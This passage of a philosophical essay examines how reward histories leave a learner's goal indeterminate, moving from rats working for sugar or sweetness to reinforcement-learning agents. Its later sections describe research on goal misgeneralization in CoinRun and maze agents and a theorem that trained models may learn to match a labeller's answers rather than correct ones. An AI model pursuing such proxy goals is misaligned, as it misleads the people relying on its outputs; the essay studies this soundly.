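Suppose we accept one of these solutions, so that C is about the thing in the sand. That thing is a snake, but it is also a predator, a venomous animal and a long, legless one. The rat saw, heard and smelled all of these at once, because they were the same object. The new smell it learned was another sign of the snake, but equally a sign of something dangerous. Further learning of this kind could give the rat many more signs of the object without separating any two of its properties.

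Encounters with other animals would separate the candidate contents. A gopher snake is not venomous, but it does eat kangaroo rats. A small snake that eats only insects is harmless, and an owl is dangerous but not a snake. If the rat never encountered any of these animals, its history contains no occasion on which "snake" was true and "dangerous thing" was false, or the reverse. If the rat later began to enter C at the sound of an owl, we would face the same question as with the fox and the shrew, whether C had represented danger all along or had acquired a new content.

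The success-based answer favours "dangerous thing" over "long, legless thing", because the snake's shape did not itself harm the rat. Even "dangerous thing" may be too broad, since a sudden leap is a good way to dodge a snake's strike but may be a poor way to avoid an owl that is already diving. For the leap to work, perhaps something on the ground had to be about to strike.

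## The rat that works for sweet water

The kangaroo rat's state is something like a belief, since it can be right or wrong about what is there. Desires also have contents, which determine what would satisfy them. A hungry rat in a Skinner box learns to press a lever for sugar water. Every successful press brings a sweet taste, sugar in the gut and some relief from hunger. It also brings a burst of activity in the reward system, a group of brain cells that release dopamine. The rat presses because it desires something, but all four effects came with every successful press, so its history fits four accounts of what it desires.

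The answer affects whether the rat gets what it wants. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so saccharin water satisfies the rat if it desires sweetness but not if it desires calories, however eagerly it drinks. The problem resembles the distality problem about the snake, except that this causal chain starts with the press and continues into the animal.

### Desire as what drives the learning

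A rat learns to press for sugar water only if it is in a condition to find sugar water rewarding. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske used this fact to define desire. As Ludwig describes the proposal, a "pure desire" for a stimulus R is the tendency to form a link between an internal indicator and a movement when the movement brings about R. The indicator explains why the rat presses when the light is on, and the desire explains why it presses rather than, say, scratching its ear.

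On this account, the rat desires whichever effect of pressing reinforces the pressing. The account does not specify whether that effect is the taste, the sugar, the relief or the brain signal. Researchers have to determine this by experiment, and more than one of these effects may reinforce pressing.

Ludwig cites Dennis Stampe's contribution to a 1990 symposium on the book for the doubt that Dretske has explained how a desire gives an agent a reason, meaning something that counts in favor of an action from the agent's own point of view. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, discusses an example from Warren Quinn that illustrates the difficulty. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and cannot say why he does it. Quinn used the example to argue against the theory that a desire is just a disposition to act. Dretske could reply that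 nothing reinforces Radioman's habit. But, as Pober notes, we can change the example so that Radioman's reward system does respond to each radio. If he still sees no point in turning them on, it is doubtful that reinforcement has given him a reason to.

Stich's symposium paper was about belief, but his question about Rat Chow and food also arises for desire. Ludwig adds that the tendency to form links is a state inside the rat that responds only to what reaches its senses, whatever the source. R therefore seems to be a taste on the tongue rather than the sugar water in the dish. This would be hard to accept as an account of human desire, because a parent who wants a sick child to recover wants more than to hear a doctor say that the child has recovered.

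The philosopher Jamie Whyte (not the Whyte who ran the water-maze experiments) used reinforcement to complete success semantics in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). This theory of truth holds that a belief is true in the conditions in which acting on it would satisfy the agent's desires, so it needs an account of satisfaction that doesn't already mention truth. Whyte proposed, roughly, that a desire is for the outcome that normally reinforces acting on it. The word "normally" might exclude saccharin, which rats rarely meet outside laboratories. But we then have to define "normal" without first deciding what the rat desires. Cummins raised the same difficulty about ideal conditions for perception.

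Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The rat's brain represents something about the drink, and this representation helps to produce the dopamine signal that strengthens pressing. The rat desires whatever the representation is about, so the signal is part of the mechanism of desire and not the thing desired. Carolyn Morillo identifies the signal with pleasure, and desires with episodes of pleasure. On this view the signal is the desire itself, and again not its object.

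Schroeder's theory needs a separate account of what the representation is about. If we don't know whether it represents sweetness or sugar, we don't know which the rat desires. Schroeder also distinguishes what an animal wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Schroeder treats the desire for food as a means to a deeper, unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and other quantities near their set points. The reviewer finds it a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. The child's hunger could have the function of regulating blood sugar while the child simply wants the roll.

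### Separating sweetness from sugar

In 1950 many psychologists believed that a reward works by reducing a bodily need. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this belief with saccharin, which does not reduce hunger. Hungry rats still learned to work for it, and they kept working as the trials went on.

A defender of need reduction could say that the rats had learned to value sweetness because sweet things had fed them in the past. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts that they should then have soon lost interest in saccharin, which brings no nourishment. Suppose sweetness starts with a strength of 1 as a sign of nourishment, and the learning rate is 0.3. The strength falls to 0.7 after one drink of saccharin, 0.49 after two, and about 0.03 after ten. Since the rats didn't lose interest, Sheffield and Roby concluded that sweetness is a reward in its own right.

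Sweetness without calories is a weaker reward than sugar, however. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that taste alone made animals prefer a drink and consume more of it, but reinforced their behaviour much less than sucrose did. Unlike sucrose, it did not lead them to respond more over time. Direct choices between drinks give mixed results. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, food-restricted rats came to choose saccharin over glucose, even as the glucose concentration rose from 4 to 8 per cent. In *Deletion of the sodium leak channel NALCN in dopamine neurons*, mice clearly preferred sucrose to saccharin. The drinks in such tests can differ in sweetness as well as calories, so we cannot tell from the choices which property matters more.

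The opposite test keeps the sugar and removes the taste. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used mice that lacked the molecular machinery for tasting sweetness. The mice still developed a strong preference for sucrose solution, and drinking it released dopamine in a part of the brain that usually responds to tasty food. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, had neither effect.

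Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues (2012), in *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling*, adapted the procedure. They first let each hungry, thirsty mouse choose between two water spouts to see which side it favoured, and from then on put a strong sucrose solution on the other side. After a ten-minute choice test, the mouse had access to one spout for half an hour a day for six days, with sucrose and water on alternate days. Then it chose again. Of seven mice with electrodes in the brain, five licked more at the sucrose spout than the water spout. They could not taste the sweetness, so they must have learned from what the drink did after they swallowed it.

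Sending nutrients straight to the stomach also removes the experience of drinking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes studies in which rats would not press a bar for such nutrients, and others in which they pressed only enough to earn about 30 per cent of their usual calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. These results are evidence against the idea that the rats were working for relief from hunger.

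| What the animal gets | Sweet taste | Nutrients in the gut | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin by mouth | Yes | No | Animals drink it and work for it, but it reinforces less than sugar |
| Sucrose by mouth, in sweet-blind mice | No | Yes | Most mice come to prefer the sucrose spout |
| Nutrients straight into the stomach | No | Yes | Rats work little or not at all |
| Saccharin by mouth and nutrients into the stomach | Yes | Yes | Rats learn to press for the two together |

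In the study behind the last row, saccharin alone did not keep rats pressing, so the two effects can work together when neither works well by itself. Nutrients can also change which tastes an animal likes. In a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman, described in *Ingestive Classics* (Sclafani, 2016), hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then received liquid food through a stomach tube. They came to prefer that flavour.

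Even "calories" may be the wrong description of what sugar contributes. *Dietary sugars* cites a study in which sweet-blind mice learned to prefer glucose, but not fructose, to water, although the two sugars contain the same number of calories. Perhaps the reinforcer is glucose, or some effect that glucose has on the body and fructose does not.

Sugar activates the reward system partly through MCH neurons in the hypothalamus. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that could not taste sweetness received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other. Two control groups later chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Mice without MCH neurons chose it 50 per cent of the time, the level expected by chance, though their difference from one of the control groups was only marginally significant. When mice that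 could taste both sweeteners drank sucralose, stimulating their MCH neurons increased dopamine release and led them to prefer sucralose to sucrose, reversing their usual preference.

These experiments undermine the assumption that only one effect reinforces pressing. If both sweetness and sugar in the gut can reinforce it, Dretske has to say that the rat has either two desires or one desire for "sweetness or sugar". Two desires seem more plausible, because an experimenter can remove one and leave the other, as in the sweet-blind mice. The maze rat's place state and turn state were separate in the same way.

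### Whether the rat acts on a desire at all

Reward could strengthen lever pressing without the rat representing what pressing brings. The lever might just trigger the movement. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this by training hungry rats to press a lever for one food and giving them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Afterwards the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced no food.

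In both of their experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Nothing unpleasant had ever followed pressing, and the rats received no food during the test from which they could learn anything new. The natural explanation is that they remembered which food the lever had produced and no longer wanted it.

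*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* discusses a rival explanation, proposed by Donahoe and colleagues, in which the sight of the lever directly calls up the food's current value. A rat might then avoid the lever because it now seems unpleasant, without considering what pressing it would do. Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and found that making one food nauseating reduced the action that had earned it. The effect is therefore specific to the food, but the lever and the chain are different objects, and either could have become unpleasant to the rat.

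The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter standard in 1990 and restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Under this standard, we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if there is evidence that the action results from a rational combination of a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome. Researchers test for the desire by changing the outcome's value, and for the belief by changing whether the action causes the outcome. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes how both tests can be run on the same animals.

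Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the second test. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal was followed by food, and so pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal once more, and the bird began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in such an experiment might still believe that its action brings food, because it gets food some of the time. But that belief does not explain why this bird started pecking again after trials on which food had come because it did not peck.

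An animal can also have a desire and still fail the test for it. Dickinson and Dawson found that when rats that have learned to press for sucrose solution while hungry become thirsty instead, the change affects their pressing only if they have previously consumed sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they do not press more for the solution, even though it is a drink. The rats seem to have to learn by experience how good sucrose is when they are thirsty.

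The same is true of learning that a food has become disgusting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for a sucrose solution. Immediately after drinking the sucrose, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats performed the first action less once they had tasted sucrose again and discovered that they now disliked it.

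These rats bear on a disagreement between Pober and Schroeder. The reward system calculates both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it can expect. Schroeder, writing with Nomy Arpaly, ties desire to the reward received, so a rat desires sucrose if sucrose would act as a reward when it arrived. Pober ties desire to the reward expected. Between the injection and the next taste, sucrose would no longer have been a reward, but the rats still performed the first action as if it would be. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that the rats were working for something they had stopped desiring, while Pober's implies that they still desired it until they tasted it, which is closer to what we would say about a person. But the second action declined before they had tasted it, so part of each rat's brain already treated sucrose as worse. Balleine and colleagues attribute the two effects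 to different processes, and there may be no single answer to whether the whole rat still desired sucrose.

Passing these tests once also doesn't settle how an animal will act later. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that actions can depend on a representation of the goal at first and become habits with long practice. After enough training, a rat may press a lever for food it would refuse to eat.

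Devaluation can show that a rat represents its reward, but it is less useful for showing which of the reward's properties the rat wants. Thirsty rats become less likely to perform an action that earned them a flavoured drink if the flavour has since made them ill, even though the flavour had little to do with why they worked for the drink. The rats' representation of the drink evidently includes more than what made it rewarding.

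### Whether it wants the brain signal

The reward system's signal poses a special difficulty because it seems to be present whenever anything reinforces behaviour. Suppose a rat has 40 drinks, ten each of sugar water, saccharin, an unsweetened nutrient solution and plain water. The first three kinds always produce the signal and reinforce whatever the rat has just done, and plain water does neither. We can measure dependence as we did for the Skinner box. All 20 sweet drinks reinforce, as do 10 of the 20 others, so reinforcement depends on sweetness to a degree of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The figure is also 0.5 for nutrients, but it is 1 for both "sweet or nutritious" and the signal.

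If we add ten drinks of plain water during which an experimenter triggers the signal directly, and these reinforce too, the figure for "sweet or nutritious" drops to 0.5, because half of the 20 drinks that are neither sweet nor nutritious now reinforce. The figure for the signal is still 1. Real experiments also support the signal over "sweet or nutritious". Stimulating MCH neurons made a drink without calories more attractive than sugar, and in Shea's example, a rat presses a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain, without any drink.

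If a desire is for whatever reinforcement most closely depends on, the rat desires the signal. So does every other animal with such a system, whatever it is working for. That makes the answer uninformative, like the proposal that the rat in Stich's box represents only that pressing will bring food. It cannot explain why one rat works for sugar and another for salt unless we add what each finds rewarding. But an uninformative claim can still be true. Hedonists think that everyone ultimately desires pleasure, and it would not trouble them that this applies equally to everyone.

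In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, almost all the rats preferred saccharin to intravenous cocaine, even when the dose of cocaine increased. Cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system, so this is some evidence against the hypothesis that rats simply want as much dopamine as possible. A defender of this hypothesis can reply that sweetness produces a quicker or better-timed signal. Experimenters could test that, but if "the signal" just means whatever brain event determines the rat's choice, no choice could count against the hypothesis.

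Devaluation also cannot rule out that the rat wants sucrose only as a means to the signal, because such a rat would stop pressing when it learned that sucrose no longer produces the signal.

Schroeder would answer that the signal is the mechanism by which a desire operates, not what the desire is for. De Font Reaulx similarly recommends reading reward signals as informing an agent about value rather than constituting it. The distinction is a good one, since a cook may rely on a thermometer without wanting it to read 70 degrees for its own sake. But the distinction shows only that a signal can guide an animal without being what the animal wants, not that this is true of the rat.

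A better argument is to require the same kind of evidence for every candidate. Adams and Dickinson's rats changed their behaviour when the food they had earned lost its value but not when another food did, which is evidence that they represented the earned food. To show that a rat represents its own reward signal, we would need behaviour that depends on information about the signal and that we could not explain equally well by what the rat represents about food, taste or its own feelings. None of the experiments described here provides this evidence. Requiring it does not assume that rats desire sugar, so the argument is not circular. The signal hypothesis is left unsupported, but it is not refuted.

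Dretske cannot use this argument about pure desires. A pure desire for R is only a tendency to learn from R, and a rat can have that tendency without representing R. So he cannot exclude the signal on the grounds that the rat does not represent it.

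## The game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin

Researchers have to find out by experiment what reinforces a rat's lever pressing. When the learner is a computer program that plays a video game, reward is a number assigned by another program, and researchers can read the rule for assigning it. They can also record every level the learner plays and train a new learner from scratch with one thing changed. The coextension problem still arises, for example in a simple game called CoinRun.

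*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how agents handle levels they haven't seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching the coin brings the only reward and ends the level. A computer can generate as many levels as training needs, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

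### When the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun from screen images. During training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level, and touching it earned 10 points. Once the agents could reach the coin reliably, the researchers tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

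The researchers also repeated the training with the coin in a random place in some levels. When only 2 per cent of levels were like this, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin in the test. Raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

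Moving right and going to the end wall also coincide in an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right.

These agents also have a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept running. As with the maze rat's place state and turn state, the same reinforcement history produced two parts that respond to different things.

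The critic is easier to interpret than the part that chooses the moves, because it is clearer what would count as an error. Training corrects the critic's estimate against the reward that arrives, so the estimate has the function of matching that reward. A high estimate at a wall with no coin is therefore an error, whatever feature of the picture produced it.

### What the training fixed

"Reach the coin", "reach the end" and "move right" all earned the same reward during training. A run touched the coin if and only if it reached the end, so on the measure used for the Skinner box, reward depended on each of these to a degree of 1. But only touching the coin caused the reward. Without a coin, reaching the wall would have earned nothing, and if the wall had been further back, touching the coin would still have earned 10 points. In Reynolds's experiment, neither red nor the triangle caused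 the food, whereas here one of the coextensive properties caused the reward and a different one came to control the agent's behaviour.

In every training level, the coin was to the right. Suppose some state of the network makes the agent run right. A success-based theorist might say that this state represents that there is a coin to the right, because that is why running right succeeded. But Shea counts a state as correlating with a condition only if it makes the condition more probable, and no state can raise a probability that is already 1. By this standard, the coin's being on the right is more like the power supply in Stich's box, which was also constant.

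The state might instead be a goal or an instruction, and then the question is what would satisfy it. "Move right" describes the movement the state produces, while "get the coin" describes the result that explains why training preserved it. ("Get the reward" would also fit every run, but as with the rat and its dopamine signal, nothing here specifically supports it.)

The moved-coin test shows that the coin's position does not control where the agent goes, but it doesn't exclude "get the coin" as the content of the state. A commuter who always catches the London train from platform 2 may walk there on a day when the train leaves from platform 3. The platform number guided her, but she still wanted to go to London. There is other evidence of what she wants, such as what she does when she hears the announcement. The agent, however, ran past a coin in plain view, so the only support for "get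 the coin" is its reinforcement history.

Looking inside a network can provide another kind of evidence. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that looks for cheese in mazes and identified 11 channels, or groups of units, whose activity tracks the cheese. When the researchers edited this activity as if the cheese were at a square they chose, the agent became more likely to go there. The average probability of taking the path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits are good evidence that the channels help set the agent's destination, but they don't show whether the channels represent the destination as cheese or just as a place to go.

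### Training again with one change

Researchers can train artificial agents with a different history, whereas we could only imagine a different past for the fox that met a shrew. The choice of what to change is also less arbitrary than it was for the fox, because moving the coin changes the levels but not the rule for awarding the reward. Rewarding agents for reaching a wall with no coin would be a different reinforcement contingency.

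*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that a small change to training in CoinRun was enough to make agents go to coins anywhere in a level. The agents had trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of each level.

These results don't generalise to every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10 per cent of the training levels. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of the training levels was enough to make agents go to the cheese instead of the dish.

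They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the best possible score on a level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the levels. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is at most α below the best. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best average, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at this one. This holds, for example, when α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent, as it did in the experiments.

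The corner-seeking agents are a problem for theories that tie content to what learning would correct. The cheese was elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels, so cheese and corner were not coextensive, and those levels establish that reward depended on the cheese. Standard training still didn't correct the agents, but a method that repeatedly returned to the levels where the agent fell furthest short did. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, two agents that both head for the corner might therefore have different contents, as two foxes might. It is harder to accept that content could also depend on whether the levels that separate cheese from corner make up 1 per cent of the training or 10.

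Retraining also produces a new agent, so, like further training for the pigeons, it doesn't reveal what a state of the original learner represented.

What an agent learns also depends on its make-up and earlier training, as it did with the pigeons. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it mostly followed colour. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that 108 agents that had learned to find objects such as a red cross generally followed shape more than colour.

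Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on a second, and what the agents had learned about the first still affected their later choices. When the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned less about the second object's new feature. Reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. This resembles blocking, and Brown and Young's model of it draws on the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

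### Whether training gives a network functions

All this assumes that training can give functions to a network's states. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it can. Training adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, and keeps the arrangements that perform better. They compare this process with natural selection.

They recognise an important difference between genetic mutation, which is random, and training, which moves the weights in a direction that improves performance. They think this doesn't matter for teleosemantics, because both evolution and training make it possible to distinguish normal from abnormal performance. That seems right on Wright's definition of function, which requires only that a thing be there because of what it does. The difference is also smaller for a game-playing agent, which tries out varied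 moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that turn out well.

Selection may not be necessary. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that learning is enough on some leading theories, including Shea's. Landau and Keren (2026) discuss this feature of Shea's view in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. Shea holds that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from feedback. By the same reasoning, if someone typed in the CoinRun agent's weights by pure luck, the resulting network would play equally well but have no learned functions until it had its own history.

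A state can have a function without having a definite content. The function that Goldstein and Levinstein describe is a contribution to good performance, and a state makes the same contribution whether it represents the coin or the wall. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to artificial systems, repeats Fodor's complaint about flies and small dark things. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training. Adding correlation doesn't help in this case, because in CoinRun's training levels a state that correlated with being near the coin also correlated with being near the wall.

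Landau and Keren recommend identifying the vehicles inside a network and working out how each contributes to success and failure. This method would help with the cheese-tracking channels, which have an identifiable effect on where the agent goes, but it would not settle whether a state that only sends an agent to the right has the content "move right" or "get the coin", because both descriptions fit the state's contribution to success.

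### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the problem is more fundamental. In their example, a mouse heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. Its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might be to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later, and to eat all of it or only the protein. If the propositions p₁ to pₙ describe a goal, we can always add another, pₙ₊₁, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which description of the mouse's goal is correct. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system.

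Experiments can answer some of these questions. An experimenter can replace the cheese with another piece, or offer the protein separately, much as researchers separated sweetness from calories. Such tests are easy to run on artificial agents. Brown and Young tested each of their agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the pairs they had held back. A description of an agent's goal that got most of these choices wrong would be a bad one, regardless of who gave it.

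No set of tests will rule out every finer description of an agent's goal, but some of the distinctions those descriptions draw may correspond to nothing in the agent. If nothing in its past or present distinguishes "this coin" from "a coin", the natural conclusion is that its goal doesn't distinguish them either, as Shea says of the robot's power source. The goal is then coarse, but it can still be an objective fact that the agent has it.

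Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. They suggest that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that no common pattern reveals it. Even if so, each network could still have its own state that functions as its goal, as the maze-solving network seems to. They add that a goal may depend partly on the environment, since a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of something yellow. Historical theories of content also make goals depend partly on the environment, but they treat the mouse's past dealings with cheese as an objective fact about the mouse.

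Two descriptions of a goal can differ without describing different goals. Langosco and colleagues awarded 10 points for the coin and Armstrong and colleagues awarded 1, but nobody would say that their agents learned different goals because of this. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that if a function u assigns a value to each outcome, then au + b expresses the same preferences as long as a is greater than 0. They treat the numbers as the form of a goal and the preferences as its meaning.

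This doesn't settle the choice between the coin and the end of the level. In the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" rank every way of playing in the same order, so they express the same preference. They differ once we include levels where the coin is elsewhere. To choose between them, we would first have to decide which levels count, and the agent's history includes only the original ones.

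### Correct answers and the labeller's answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about this kind of ambiguity. In one of its examples, an agent learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the code, and every training label is right. An agent that gives the correct answer therefore earns the same reward in training as one that gives the engineer's answer. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

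A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals under all the training conditions. If such training could produce any agent that does as well as possible under those conditions, it could produce one that pursues the second goal. That agent would do badly by the first goal wherever the two goals diverge sharply. This can happen even with perfect labels, as long as the engineer would make mistakes on some code outside the training.

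The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the agents that perform equally well. Real training seems to favour some of them, since Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated their training from different random starting points. So the theorem shows that the reward alone does not determine whether an agent learns the correct answers or the engineer's, and that whatever does determine this must come from the learner or the training method. It doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely.

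The theorem is also about behaviour. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by the policies it would follow under different conditions, so agents with different goals, in their sense, must behave differently under some conditions. But two states could differ in content without leading to different behaviour, as "three-angled" and "three-sided" might.

In CoinRun, the coin caused the reward and the wall did not. With the engineer's labels, the correctness of the code influenced the label and the label determined the reward, so both were causes, and choosing between them is a distality problem. Matching the label explains the agent's success without further assumptions, while being correct explains it only if we add that the engineer judged correctly. Shea prefers unmediated explanations, so his account favours the label, as it favoured the armed bar over the light. A defender of "correct" can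 reply that matching the label comes close to restating that the agent earned its reward, and Shea also rules out earning reward as a content.

The case for the label is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes during training. If 4 labels in 100 are wrong, an agent that always answers correctly earns 96 rewards, while one that always matches the engineer earns 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible gives the engineer's answers.

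This affects a proposal about language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training, in which people rate a model's answers for truthfulness, can give it the function of producing true statements. But people can rate answers only by what they believe, so when their beliefs are false, the reward follows the beliefs, just as the rat's food followed switch B when the wiring was loose.
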